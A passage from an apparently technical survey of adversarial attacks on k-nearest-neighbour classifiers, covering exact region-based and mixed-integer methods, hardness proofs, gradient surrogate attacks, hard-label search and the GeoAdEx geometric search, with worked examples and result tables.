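| a2, b1, b2 | B | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| a1, b1, b2 | B | (0.5, 1) | 1.118 | 0.833 |

Take the third cell, where a1 is the farthest point. An input (x, y) belongs to it if a2, b1 and b2 are all at least as close as a1, which gives

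2x − 3y ≥ 0.5, x ≥ 1 and 3x − y ≥ 3.

The second constraint requires a move of at least 1 to the right, and (1, 0) satisfies the other two. In the fourth cell, the binding constraint is x + 2y ≥ 2.5, which means that b2 is at least as close as a2. The nearest point on its boundary is (0.5, 1).

The quadratic programs for three neighbours gave the same two changes, so the adversarial distance is again 1, compared with 1.118 for k = 1.

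The nearest cell also depends on how the attacker measures the change. Under ℓ∞ the fourth cell is nearer, because the attacker can spread the change equally over both coordinates. The point (0.833, 0.833) satisfies x + 2y ≥ 2.5, and no coordinate changes by more than 0.833.

### Searching only some of the regions

For larger problems, Yang and colleagues use an approximate version of the attack. It takes the training points with a wrong label that are closest to z and solves the program only for the regions that contain them. In the k-NN experiments it searched 50 regions.

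In the example, b1 is the closest B point to z. Its three nearest neighbours, counting itself, are b1, b2 and a1, so it lies in the fourth cell. An attack that searches only this region finds a change of size 1.118, which is 12% too large. Also searching the region that contains b2 gives the correct answer.

Yang and colleagues argue that the approximate attack always returns a valid adversarial example, because each region it searches contains a training point with a wrong label. This is right for k = 1, unless the training data contain the same point with two labels. The nearest training point to b1 is b1 itself, so the region around it has label B. The argument fails for k > 1, because the classifier can give a training point's position a different label from the point's own. If the two other points nearest to a B point both belong to class A, a 3-NN classifier labels that position A.

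A small example on a number line shows what can go wrong. Let class A have training points at −1 and 1, let class B have training points at 0, 8 and 9, and let the test point be 0.5. With k = 3, the line has three regions:

| Inputs | Three nearest points | Label |
|---|---|---|
| up to 3.5 | −1, 0, 1 | A |
| 3.5 to 4.5 | 0, 1, 8 | B |
| from 4.5 | 1, 8, 9 | B |

The nearest B point to the test point is 0, and its region has label A. The test point already lies in that region, so the program returns a change of size zero, which leaves the label unchanged. An implementation has to discard such regions, or at least check the label of the final input. The attack as described in the paper contains no such check. The README of Yang and colleagues' released code gives the command for running the attack on a 3-NN classifier with 50 regions but does not mention the problem.

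The example has a second problem, which a label check doesn't solve. The smallest change that flips the label moves the input from 0.5 to 3.5, a distance of 3. But the region between 3.5 and 4.5 contains no training point, so the approximate attack never searches it, however many regions it is allowed to search. The closest label change it can find is at 4.5, a distance of 4. With k = 1, every region contains its own training point, so searching more regions eventually gives the exact answer. With k = 3, there can be up to 367 billion regions, and the 13,007 digit images lie in at most 13,007 of them.

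### Results on nine data sets

Yang and colleagues compared their attacks with three others on nine two-class data sets. They scaled all features to lie between 0 and 1, reduced the images to 25 features with principal component analysis, and measured the size of changes in the ℓ∞ norm. Each figure is an average over 100 correctly classified test points.

The direct attack moves the input towards the centre of the k nearest training points of the other class. The black-box attack uses only the labels that the classifier returns. The kernel attack follows the gradient of a smooth substitute for the classifier. The table shows the mean size of the change for the region-based attacks and for the best of these three:

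| Data set | Features | Exact, k = 1 | Approximate, k = 1 | Best other, k = 1 | Approximate, k = 3 | Best other, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 14 | 0.151 | 0.151 | 0.336 | 0.278 | 0.391 |
| Cancer | 10 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.223 | 0.204 | 0.329 |
| Covtype | 54 | 0.066 | 0.067 | 0.130 | 0.108 | 0.200 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.078 | 0.130 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirt or shirt | 25 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.080 | 0.051 | 0.129 |
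| Fashion-MNIST, dress or sandal | 25 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.187 | 0.094 | 0.234 |
| Fourclass | 2 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.109 | 0.096 | 0.101 |
| Halfmoon | 2 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.070 | 0.096 | 0.105 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 25 | 0.070 | 0.073 | 0.161 | 0.097 | 0.221 |

For both values of k, the direct attack was the best of the other attacks on eight of the nine data sets, and the black-box attack was the best on the Australian data set. With one neighbour, the approximate attack's changes were never more than about 4% larger than the exact minimum. The direct attack's changes were about 21% larger than the minimum on the two data sets with two features, and 2.3 to 2.8 times the minimum on the three image sets.

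Part of that gap probably comes from using ℓ∞, which measures only the largest change to any feature. A linear program can spread a change evenly over 25 features, whereas a straight-line move towards a training point changes some features much more than others. In the ℓ2 experiments of Wang and colleagues, a single straight-line move on MNIST was only 24% longer than necessary.

With three neighbours, the approximate attack again had the smallest mean change on every dataset, but there is no exact figure to compare it with. If the attack kept any regions with the wrong label, these means would include some unsuccessful changes and be too small. This is most likely to matter on the diabetes data, where a 1-NN classifier gets only 69.5% of test points right, so many training points probably have neighbours of the other class. Such points should be rare in the MNIST digits, where a 1-NN classifier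 gets 97.5% right.

The figures for k = 3 are higher than the exact ones for k = 1 on every data set, but this doesn't establish that 3-NN is more robust. An approximate attack can overestimate the distance, and the test points differ because each classifier was tested on points that it classifies correctly.

### Why k ends up in the exponent

Barceló and colleagues (2025, revised January 2026) studied whether a better algorithm could avoid this growth. They prove that, under Euclidean distance with two classes, an algorithm can find the nearest flip in time n^O(k). The exponent grows in proportion to k, so the time is polynomial for any fixed k.

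Their algorithm chooses (k + 1)/2 wrong-class points and exempts up to (k − 1)/2 true-class points, as Wang and colleagues' exact method for k > 1 does, so it doesn't need the complete set of neighbours. *Nearest Neighbors Counterfactuals* (Magagnini and De Leone, 2025) presents an optimisation method that Barceló and colleagues describe as very similar to theirs, but without a running-time analysis.

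The saving is modest. With k = 3 and 6,500 training points in each class, there are about 137 billion combinations to try, compared with about 183 billion wrong-label regions.

A much faster algorithm would keep k out of the exponent of n, with a running time such as 2^k · n². With n = 10,000 and k = 5, that is 3.2 billion steps, compared with 10^20 for n^5. Barceló and colleagues show that the problem is W[1]-hard, so an algorithm of this kind is unlikely to exist. Researchers widely believe that W[1]-hard problems cannot be solved without the parameter, here k, in the exponent of n. If k has no fixed limit, the problem is NP-complete.

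The proof turns a search for cliques into an attack on a k-NN classifier. A clique is a group of nodes in a graph in which every two nodes share an edge. To find out whether a graph has a clique of c nodes, Barceló and colleagues build a training set as follows:

1. Every node becomes a wrong-class training point at the same distance α from the test point z.
2. Two of these points are also α apart if their nodes share an edge, and slightly farther apart if they don't.
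3. There are c true-class points at z or extremely close to it, and the classifier uses k = 2c − 1 neighbours.

To flip the label, the attacker must find an input that is at least as close to c wrong-class points as to z. If the c nodes form a clique, their points and z are all the same distance apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. The centre of this shape is equally far from all of them, at a distance of α√(c / (2(c + 1))). If even one pair of nodes is not joined by an edge, the points are more spread out and the attacker has to move farther.

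Two graphs, each with six nodes and three edges at every node, illustrate the difference. The first consists of the edges of a triangular prism and contains triangles. The second has two groups of three nodes, with every node in one group joined to every node in the other, and contains no triangle. The construction gives α = √12 for both graphs. With c = 3, and so k = 5, the adversarial distance ε* is 2.121 for the prism and 2.191 for the other graph. Computing ε* exactly therefore reveals which graph contains a triangle, and a fast attack for large k would provide a fast way to find large cliques.

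This is a worst-case result, and its construction uses more than n² features for a graph of n nodes, so it doesn't rule out a fast exact attack on data with few features. On a number line, for example, there are only n − k + 1 regions to check.

The question is partly open for three or more classes when k ≥ 3. The algorithm extends to several classes, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of classes. When k = 1, the number of classes makes no difference because the attacker can treat all the wrong labels as one.

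### When the classifier ranks neighbours by ℓ1 or Hamming distance

If the classifier itself ranks neighbours by ℓ1 distance, the problem is NP-complete even for k = 1, because the set of inputs at least as close to one training point as to another need not be convex. Suppose the training points are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The inputs (1, −9) and (−9, 1) are both at ℓ1 distance 10 from each training point, but their midpoint, (−4, −4), is at distance 8 from (0, 0) and 10 from (1, 1). The set of inputs at least as close to (1, 1) as to (0, 0) therefore contains both inputs but not their midpoint. A quadratic or linear program can't describe a nonconvex region like this.

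Barceló and colleagues prove the hardness result using a version of the knapsack problem in which the task is to pack items worth at least half the total value without exceeding a weight limit. Each item becomes a feature, and the test point is at the origin. In each feature, the wrong-class point's coordinate equals the item's weight, and the true-class point's coordinate is slightly smaller, by an amount proportional to the item's value.

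Suppose there are two items, with weights 3 and 2 and values 2 and 1. The construction puts the wrong-class point at (3, 2) and the true-class point at (2.5, 1.75). Increasing the first feature from 0 to 2.5 brings the input closer to both points equally, so the attacker gains nothing. Only the last stretch, from 2.5 to 3, moves the input towards the wrong-class point and away from the true-class point. The second feature works the same way, but its last stretch is too short to flip the label on its own. The smallest change that flips the label moves the input to (2.875, 0), where both points are 2.125 away.

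With many features, the attacker must choose which ones to move almost all the way and which to leave unchanged. This is equivalent to choosing which items to pack in the knapsack problem, and nobody knows a fast method that always finds the right answer.

This is consistent with the linear programs for ℓ1 changes in the previous section, because the classifier there still ranked neighbours by Euclidean distance. Barceló and colleagues leave open whether the problem is also hard for ℓp distances with p > 2, which raise the coordinate differences to the power p instead of squaring them.

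A common distance for inputs made of zeros and ones is Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two inputs differ. With these inputs and this distance, the problem is NP-complete for every odd k. The proof uses vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge in a graph.

For k = 1, the test point is all ones, each edge becomes a true-class point, and a single wrong-class point starts slightly farther away. Switching a node's bit to zero moves the input one step closer to the wrong-class point and to every edge that doesn't include the node, and one step away from every edge that does. An edge's point therefore ends up farther from the input than the wrong-class point only if the attacker switches off at least one of the edge's two nodes. One additional bit makes up for the wrong-class point's greater starting distance. The smallest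 successful change then corresponds to the smallest vertex cover.

### Solvers for the hard cases

NP-complete problems of moderate size are often solvable in practice. Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2023), in *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization*, gave the first optimisation model for finding the nearest flip of a k-NN classifier. It is a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each training point xᵢ has a variable λᵢ, which is 1 if the point is among the k nearest neighbours of the changed input x and 0 otherwise. A further variable Δ is the radius of a ball around x that separates the neighbours from the rest:

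‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ Δ + M(1 − λᵢ) and ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ Δ − Mλᵢ.

Here M is a large constant. If λᵢ = 1, the first constraint puts xᵢ inside the ball and the second has no effect. If λᵢ = 0, the second constraint applies and the first has no effect. The λᵢ must add up to k, and fewer than half of the neighbours may belong to the true class. The solver minimises the distance from z to x subject to these constraints.

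The model handles ℓ1 distance, but it becomes slow with large training sets. Solvers usually begin by letting the λᵢ take fractional values, which gives a lower bound on the answer. With a large M, fractional values satisfy the constraints too easily, so the lower bound is often zero, which is useless.

Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming*, reduce the size of the problem in two ways. The first is to filter out distant training points. Suppose a change of size D to the input z is known to flip its label, and the k nearest neighbours of the changed input are all within r of it. By the triangle inequality, every input within D of z has at least k training points within 2D + r. A training point more than 3D + r from z can't be among the k nearest neighbours of any such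 input, so removing it doesn't affect the answer.

The second approach is to solve a simplified problem and correct it step by step. Leaving out true-class points can only make a flip easier, so the solution without them gives a lower bound on the true distance. Contardo and colleagues also group the wrong-class points and let each group join the neighbours as a whole. If the resulting input flips the real classifier's label, it is optimal. If not, they add the omitted true-class points that are among its neighbours, split the groups involved, and solve again. The lower bound never decreases between rounds.

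They tested these methods with ℓ1 distance on subsets of nine data sets, with up to 4,000 training points and k = 5, 15, 25 or 35. The geometric mean time fell from 780 seconds for the original model to 451 seconds for the best new method. Runs that hit the one-hour limit count as one hour, so the true means are higher. The best method uses constraint programming, which searches over whole-number values and rules out combinations that violate the constraints. It requires rounding the features to a grid, which may exclude the smallest change.

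Barceló and colleagues ran their own tests only for k = 1. For binary inputs, they compared an integer quadratic program with a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Under Hamming distance, an input is closer to q than to p if it agrees with q in more than half of the positions where p and q differ. The SAT encoding has one such condition for every pair of a wrong-class and a true-class point, so 500 points in each class give 250,000 conditions. The solver can only check whether the class can be changed within a given number of bit changes, so a binary search finds the smallest number.

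On random data, the integer program scaled considerably better than the SAT solver, although it ran on eight processor threads and the SAT solver ran on one. Barceló and colleagues report that problems with hundreds of features and thousands of training points took less than two minutes on a 2020 laptop.

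## Gradient-based attacks: replacing the vote with a smooth function

The exact methods slow down as k grows because they have to try more combinations of neighbours. Gradient descent avoids this search by starting from an input and repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that reduces a loss fastest. The k-NN vote has no useful gradient, so the attacker follows the gradient of a surrogate, a smooth function that behaves roughly like the vote, and checks the result on the real classifier. This can take only seconds per image even with several neighbours, but the size of the change to the image depends on how closely the surrogate matches the classifier near the decision boundary.

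### The soft-minimum surrogate

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked a 1-NN classifier in this way. In their surrogate every training point votes, with a weight that falls quickly with distance:

share of class A at x = (sum of e^(−‖x − p‖²) over the A points p) / (sum of e^(−‖x − p‖²) over all training points p).

In this soft minimum, the nearest point usually dominates, but the others still count. In the four-point example, class A has a share of 98.5% at the test point z. At (1, 0.5), where the true 1-NN boundary comes closest to z, class A's share is still 59% because three points tie for nearest and two of them belong to class A. The fourth point, b2, is farther away and adds only about a third of a vote to class B.

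An attacker who relies on the surrogate therefore changes the input more than necessary. The closest input to z at which class A's share drops to 50% is about (1.05, 0.61), a change of size 1.216, but a change of size 1.118 is enough. Checking the real classifier along the way helps only if the path reaches a real label change close to z. For example, on a straight line from z in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, the real label first changes at (1.15, 0.5), a change of size 1.254.

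Multiplying the squared distances by a constant makes the surrogate sharper. With a factor of 10, the nearest 50% point is only 1.135 from z. But class B's share at z falls from 1.5% to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so ordinary computer arithmetic rounds class A's share to exactly 1. The gradient then disappears unless the attacker works with logarithms.

Papernot and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples made for one kind of model also fool others, and did not look for the smallest change. They used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step and changes every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.25, one of their settings, gives an ℓ2 size of 7, compared with an average adversarial distance of about 1.5 for 1-NN. k-NN classifiers and deep neural networks were the most resistant to examples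 made for other models, which is a reason to build a surrogate specifically for k-NN.

### The 2019 attack: guide samples and a soft threshold

The soft minimum imitates a single nearest neighbour. For larger k, the surrogate has to reflect the fact that a training point either has a full vote or none. A point votes if its distance from the input is at most η, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. In their 2019 attack, Sitawarin and Wagner replace this hard threshold with a sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−4t)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. They choose m training points, which they later called guide samples, and

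minimise Σ wᵢ σ(‖xᵢ − (z + δ)‖ − η) + c‖δ‖².

Here xᵢ is a guide sample, and wᵢ is 1 if it has the wrong label the attacker wants and −1 otherwise. A guide with that label contributes 0.98 to the sum when it is 1 unit outside the threshold and 0.02 when it is 1 unit inside, so the attacker lowers the loss by bringing such guides inside. The last term penalises large changes. The attacker sets c by five rounds of binary search, raising it after a success to look for a smaller change and lowering it after a failure.

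To save time, Sitawarin and Wagner kept η fixed at the average distance from a training point to its k-th nearest neighbour. They also chose the guides only once, taking the m nearest points from the wrong class whose mean was closest to z.

On MNIST with k = 75, the attack cut accuracy to 10%, nearly as low as the mean attack did. Its successful changes were smaller, with an average ℓ2 size of 6.565, compared with about 8.6 for the mean attack.

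Taking every guide from one wrong class has a drawback. With a single guide, the loss pulls the input straight towards the guide and the penalty pulls the input straight back, so the input stays on the line between z and the guide. The attack is then no better than the straight-line attack, which can overshoot by an arbitrarily large factor.

### What changed in 2020

The next year Sitawarin and Wagner published a stronger version, which has the attacker

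minimise Σ max{wᵢ(‖xᵢ − (z + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0} + c‖δ‖².

The attack now uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, instead of the sigmoid. The sigmoid was designed for cosine distance, which stays within a narrow range. Euclidean distances can be much larger, which can make the exponential in the sigmoid overflow or underflow. The sigmoid is also nearly flat away from its threshold. At 3 units outside the threshold, its slope is about 40,000 times smaller than at the threshold. The small constant Δ is the margin that keeps the attack from ending on a tie.

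Half the guides now come from the true class, and the loss pushes the input away from them. Pulling the input towards a wrong-class point q and pushing it equally away from a true-class point p moves it in the direction q − p, the shortest way across their bisector. In the earlier two-point example with h = 100, the straight-line attack makes a change of size 50.01. The combined pull and push moves the input directly to the right, so a change of size 1 is enough.

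The attacker also recomputes the guides and the threshold as the input moves. The four-point example with k = 1 shows why. It has one guide from each class, initially b1 and a1, and the threshold is 2. If the attacker never updates them and the size penalty is negligible, the loss falls almost to zero at (1, 0.27), which is 2 away from both guides. But a2 is closer, at 1.61, so the label is still A.

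If the attacker instead updates both at every step, the input first moves right, in the direction b1 − a1. After it has moved 0.25, a2 becomes the nearest A point and replaces a1 as a guide, so the input moves up, in the direction b1 − a2, until a1 is nearest again. With small steps, the input zigzags along the bisector of a1 and a2, which leads to the correct answer at (1, 0.5). But updating at every step takes a lot of computation, and Sitawarin and Wagner updated every 20 steps in their experiments.

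The last major change is to run the attack from several starting points, because gradient descent can get stuck where no small step improves the loss. Some runs start at training points of other classes near z. If the classifier gives such a point a label that is wrong for z, the attacker already has a successful change and only has to shrink it.

The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Start at z with a little random noise.
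2. Choose m guides, half from the true class and half from one wrong class, and compute η for the current input.
3. Take gradient steps on the loss, repeating step 2 every 20 steps.
4. Classify the input with the real k-NN from time to time, and save the smallest change that flips the label.
5. Repeat with other values of c, chosen by binary search.
6. Repeat everything from each of the three nearest wrong-class training points, and return the smallest successful change.

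Sitawarin and Wagner recommend using as few guides as possible, which is k + 1 when k is odd, because more guides generally lead to larger changes. With several classes, an attacker can also run the attack once for each wrong label and keep the best result, but this multiplies the running time by the number of wrong labels.

### The test on threes and fives

They compared the two versions with Yang and colleagues' region-based attacks on MNIST images of the digits 3 and 5. The training set had 1,000 images of each digit, with all 784 pixels, and the test set had 100 of each. The times are totals for 100 images.

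| k | Attack | Mean ℓ2 size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Region-based, exact | 2.4753 | 30 hours |
| 1 | Region-based, approximate | 2.4753 | 2 hours |
| 1 | Gradient, 2019 | 3.4337 | 1 minute |
| 1 | Gradient, 2020 | 2.7475 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Region-based, approximate | 2.9857 | 11 hours |
| 3 | Gradient, 2019 | 3.9132 | 1 minute |
| 3 | Gradient, 2020 | 2.9671 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Region-based, approximate | 3.2473 | 44 hours |
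| 5 | Gradient, 2019 | 3.9757 | 1 minute |
| 5 | Gradient, 2020 | 3.0913 | 5 minutes |

With one neighbour, the changes found by the 2020 attack are on average 11% larger than the true minimum, and those found by the 2019 attack are 39% larger. The exact attack took 30 hours, but this is due more to its implementation than to the difficulty of the problem. The faster quadratic-programming method of Wang and colleagues took about three minutes for 100 images with the full MNIST training set, though on different hardware. So for k = 1 the gradient attack is less accurate without a clear advantage in speed.

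The gradient attack has an advantage with more neighbours. At k = 5, its changes are 5% smaller than those of the approximate region-based attack, and it takes about 3 seconds per image instead of 26 minutes. If the region-based attack's average includes some unsuccessful changes, as it can for k > 1, its true average would probably be higher and the gap wider. But nobody computed the exact minimum distance for k = 3 or k = 5 here, so the gradient attack's changes could be well above the minimum.

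The newer attack also improves on the 2019 attack when the classifier uses the full MNIST training set. For a plain 5-NN classifier and 100 test images, the mean perturbation size fell from 3.3185 to 2.1869. The 2019 attack found no adversarial example for 3 of the images, while the newer one succeeded on all 100.

### Learning the vote, or averaging distances

An attacker can also train a surrogate. Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *AdvKNN*, train a small neural network, which they call a deep kNN block, to predict how the k neighbours will vote. Let pᵢ be the share of the neighbours with label i, qᵢ the share the network predicts, and t the winning label. The training loss for one input is

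−0.3 log q_t + Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The first term rewards the network for predicting the right winner. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares are from the real ones. The loss needs this second term because the label alone doesn't show how close the vote was. With k = 75, votes of 40 to 35 and 75 to 0 give the same label, but only the 40 to 35 vote suggests that the boundary may be near. Once trained, the network has gradients, so the attacker can use any standard attack on it.

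*AdvKNN* does not test this method on plain k-NN. Its k-NN classifier compares features from a neural network's last convolutional layer instead of pixels. On MNIST, the fast gradient sign method reduced that classifier's accuracy to 44% when it targeted the underlying network and to 15% when it targeted the trained block. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) uses a similar method against another kind of classifier that has no gradients. It trains a small network on the target's output shares, attacks that network, and tries the resulting adversarial examples on the target.

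Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ASK*, a different group from the one behind the quadratic programs, use a formula that needs no training. For each class c, they take the K training points nearest to the original input and compute D_c, the mean distance from the changed input to those points. The adversarial soft k-NN (ASK) loss is

L = −log( e^(−D_y/τ) / Σ e^(−D_c/τ) ),

where y is the true class, the sum runs over all classes, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in distance. The attacker increases L by moving away from the true-class points and towards the others. After every step, the attacker moves the input back within the permitted size if necessary.

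Unlike the soft minimum, this loss ignores distant training points and uses the same number of points from every class. But it fixes these points in advance. In the four-point example with K = 1, the fixed points are a1 and b1, and the surrogate gives each class 50% at (1, 0), even though the nearest point there is a2 and the real label is A.

Most of the experiments in *ASK* concern neural features, but one uses raw pixels. The table shows the classifier's accuracy when every pixel can change by up to 40 or 60 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255:

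| Data set | k | No attack | Up to 40 | Up to 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 95.5% | 76.4% | 70.5% |
| MNIST | 10 | 94% | 77.2% | 70.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 82.3% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 85% | 48.7% | 41.8% |

These results look weak compared with the exact ones for k = 1. A limit of 40 steps is 0.157 on a scale of 0 to 1. With a limit of only 0.1, the exact ℓ∞ attack of Wang, Liu and colleagues left a 1-NN classifier with 73% accuracy on MNIST and 22% on Fashion-MNIST. Using more neighbours may make the classifier more robust, but the difference on Fashion-MNIST is so large that the ASK attack probably misses many changes that would fool the classifier.

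### Searching with labels alone

A hard-label attack needs only the labels a classifier returns, so it works on k-NN without a surrogate for the vote. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) searches over directions instead of inputs. For a direction θ, let g(θ) be the distance from z to the first label change along θ. g usually changes smoothly with θ, even though the label changes abruptly as the input moves, so the attacker can try to minimise g.

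To measure g, the attacker moves along θ in small steps until the label changes, then narrows down the crossing point by binary search. To find a better direction, the attacker adds a small random vector βu to θ and measures g again. The estimated gradient is

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u,

averaged over 20 random vectors. The attacker turns θ against this gradient and repeats. A natural first direction is towards an example from another class, which makes the straight-line attack the starting point.

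In the four-point example, g is 1.414 in the direction of b1 and falls to 1.118 as the direction turns towards (1, 0.5). Beyond that, g rises steeply to 1.581 in the direction of b2. The minimum is a sharp corner because two bisectors meet there. Cheng and colleagues' strongest convergence guarantee requires g to be smooth. A weaker one allows corners but needs more steps, and neither ensures that the attacker finds the best direction overall.

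The attack also needs many queries. Against a neural network on MNIST, it reached an average ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.188 after about 23,000 queries per image and 1.011 after about 126,000, close to the 0.992 of a standard attack with full access to the network. *Sign-OPT* (2019) reduces the number of queries by using a single query to check whether a small change in direction makes g larger or smaller, without measuring by how much. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) is more recent work on speeding up the search. Using fewer queries matters most against a remote service, because an attacker who has the training set can run the k-NN classifier as often as they like.

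Yang and colleagues tested two attacks on nine data sets: a black-box, hard-label attack, which used only the classifier's labels, and a kernel attack, which followed the gradient of the soft minimum. The hard-label attack found smaller changes on seven data sets with k = 1 and on eight with k = 3, so using a surrogate that fits the classifier badly can evidently be worse than using none.

### Missing guarantees and the trouble with ℓ∞

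None of these attacks can show that the change it finds is the smallest possible, or that a point is safe. For example, the 2019 attack failed on three MNIST images, but those images must have adversarial examples because the classifier gives other labels elsewhere in the input space.

The attacks do particularly badly when the attacker measures changes in ℓ∞. In ℓ∞ tests by Yang and colleagues, the soft-minimum attack on 1-NN found changes that were on average 1.5 to 6.4 times the exact minimum, depending on the data set. The hard-label attack found changes 1.4 to 4.8 times the minimum. In ℓ2, the gradient attack that Wang, Liu and colleagues tested on a smoothed 1-NN classifier came within about 12% of the minimum. The gap is large, though the data and preparation also differed.

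One reason is that the ℓ∞ size depends only on the largest change to any coordinate. A gradient step therefore shrinks one coordinate at a time, which often leaves another as the largest. Linear programming avoids this problem because it limits all the coordinates at once.

The 2019 attack set a fixed limit of 0.2 per pixel instead of minimising the ℓ∞ size, but the 75-NN classifier still had 85% accuracy. Sitawarin and Wagner suspected that the limit was too small and that ℓ∞ is a poor choice against a classifier that uses Euclidean distance. The exact results for 1-NN suggest that accuracy stayed high at least partly because the attack was weak. Sitawarin and Wagner restricted their 2020 attack to ℓ2, arguing that gradient methods are generally bad at finding the smallest ℓ∞ change.

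### Newer surrogates

Recent work offers better tools for these attacks, although experiments have so far used them for other purposes. *LapSum* (2025) gives a smooth version of selecting the k largest items from a list, the step that makes k-NN hard to differentiate. It uses this smooth selection to train neural networks whose features suit a k-NN classifier, reaching 99.4% accuracy on MNIST. *Fast LapSum* (2026) extends the operation to lists of a million items and uses it to attack image networks by choosing which pixels to change. The attack makes a hard selection when it computes the output and uses the smooth version only for the gradient. The same method could let an attacker on k-NN keep the real vote and still have a gradient to follow.

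Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, rewrite a two-class k-NN classifier as a three-layer network with exactly the same decision boundary. They use it to explain predictions, but it would also serve as a surrogate. For odd k, let q = (k + 1)/2, the number of votes needed to win. Class A wins if its q-th nearest point is closer to the input than class B's q-th nearest point. The network's output is therefore

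g(x) = (squared distance to the q-th nearest B point) − (squared distance to the q-th nearest A point),

which is positive where the label is A and negative where it is B. The ‖x‖² terms cancel, so g is made of flat pieces. On each piece the gradient is at right angles to the bisector of the two points that currently decide the vote. With k = 1, small steps down this gradient follow the same zigzag as the 2020 attack and reach (1, 0.5).

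Even this exact surrogate doesn't guarantee the smallest change. With k = 3 in the four-point example, the second-nearest points to z are a2 and b2. Following the gradient takes the attacker straight to their bisector at (0.5, 1), a change of size 1.118, but the nearest flip is at (1, 0), a change of size 1. A run from another starting point might find this flip, but the attacker can't detect it from the gradient at z.

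## Geometric attacks: searching outwards cell by cell

Gradient descent can miss the nearest flip because it follows a single path away from z. A geometric attack instead searches outwards from z in all directions, ruling out closer flips before it moves further away. Sitawarin and colleagues published the first attack of this kind on k-NN, GeoAdEx, in 2021. It starts in the order-k Voronoi cell that contains z and crosses into neighbouring cells, nearest first, until it reaches one with a wrong label. The full search finds the smallest change that flips the label for any k, and a search that stops early still gives a lower bound on ε*.

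### The origin in neural networks

GeoAdEx adapts GeoCert, an algorithm that Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis developed for ReLU neural networks in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (2019). Like k-NN classifiers, these networks divide the input space into convex regions with flat sides. Within a region, the same neurons are switched on, so the network is a linear function. Crossing a facet normally switches one neuron on or off, just as crossing a facet in k-NN swaps one voter for another.

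Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on networks with at most 70 ReLU neurons. On the largest, which distinguished MNIST 1s from 7s, GeoCert took an average of 4.8 seconds per image to find the exact ℓ2 adversarial distance, while a mixed-integer solver took 4.0 seconds. On a network with 40 neurons, GeoCert took 21.9 seconds and the solver took 5.8 seconds.

GeoCert has the advantage that its lower bound keeps rising while it runs. On a third network, where neither method could finish within five minutes, GeoCert had proved a larger safe radius than the solver on every image tested. The comparison slightly favours GeoCert, because the solver tried only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and could not report a bound of, say, 2.25.

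### The search, step by step

GeoAdEx keeps a list of the cells it has visited and a priority queue of facets, each stored with its distance from z. The queue always returns the nearest facet first.

1. Find the k training points nearest to z. They define the starting cell. Mark it as visited and put its facets in the queue.
2. Remove the nearest facet from the queue and look at the cell on its far side.
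3. If the search has already visited that cell, go back to step 2.
4. If the cell has a wrong label, stop. The distance to the facet is ε*.
5. Otherwise mark the cell as visited, add its facets to the queue and go back to step 2.

In the four-point example with k = 3, the starting cell belongs to a1, a2 and b1. The only point outside this group is b2, so each facet marks the place where b2 replaces one of the three voters:

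| Voter that b2 replaces | Closest point of the facet to z | Distance | Label beyond the facet |
|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.707 | A |
| a1 | (1, 0) | 1 | B |
| a2 | (0.5, 1) | 1.118 | B |

The search removes the facet at 0.707 first. Beyond it, a1, a2 and b2 vote, and the label is still A. But the attacker already knows that ε* is at least 0.707, because no shorter move leaves the starting cell. The half-gap rule guaranteed only 0.167 for the same point. The second row of the table also gives an upper bound of 1.

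The new cell adds one facet that leads to an unvisited cell. It lies on the line x = 1, where b1 replaces a1. The facet's closest point to z is again (1, 0), so two facets in the queue are now at distance 1. Both lead to the cell of a2, b1 and b2, which has label B, so the search stops with ε* = 1 whichever one it removes. The gradient of the exact surrogate led to the flip at distance 1.118.

An outward search can also reach cells that contain no training point, which the approximate region-based attack never examines. In the earlier number-line example with k = 3, GeoAdEx finds the correct distance of 3 at the first facet it removes, while the region-based attack finds 4 at best.

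### Why the first wrong label is the nearest

The proof uses the straight line from z to any input y outside the visited cells. This line starts inside the visited cells and ends outside them, so it must leave through one of their outer facets, all of which are in the queue. The crossing point is no farther from z than y is, so y is at least as far from z as the nearest facet in the queue.

The search removes facets in order of distance, because a newly added facet cannot be closer than the one just removed. When a removed facet leads to a cell with the wrong label, no wrong-label input can be closer than that facet, because every cell visited before it has the right label and every point outside those cells is at least as far away. If the search stops earlier, the distance to the last facet removed is a lower bound on ε*.

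Jordan and colleagues prove that the distances never decrease. Sitawarin and colleagues restate this as a strict increase, which is slightly too strong because distances can be equal, as with the two facets at distance 1 in the example. The error does not affect the result.

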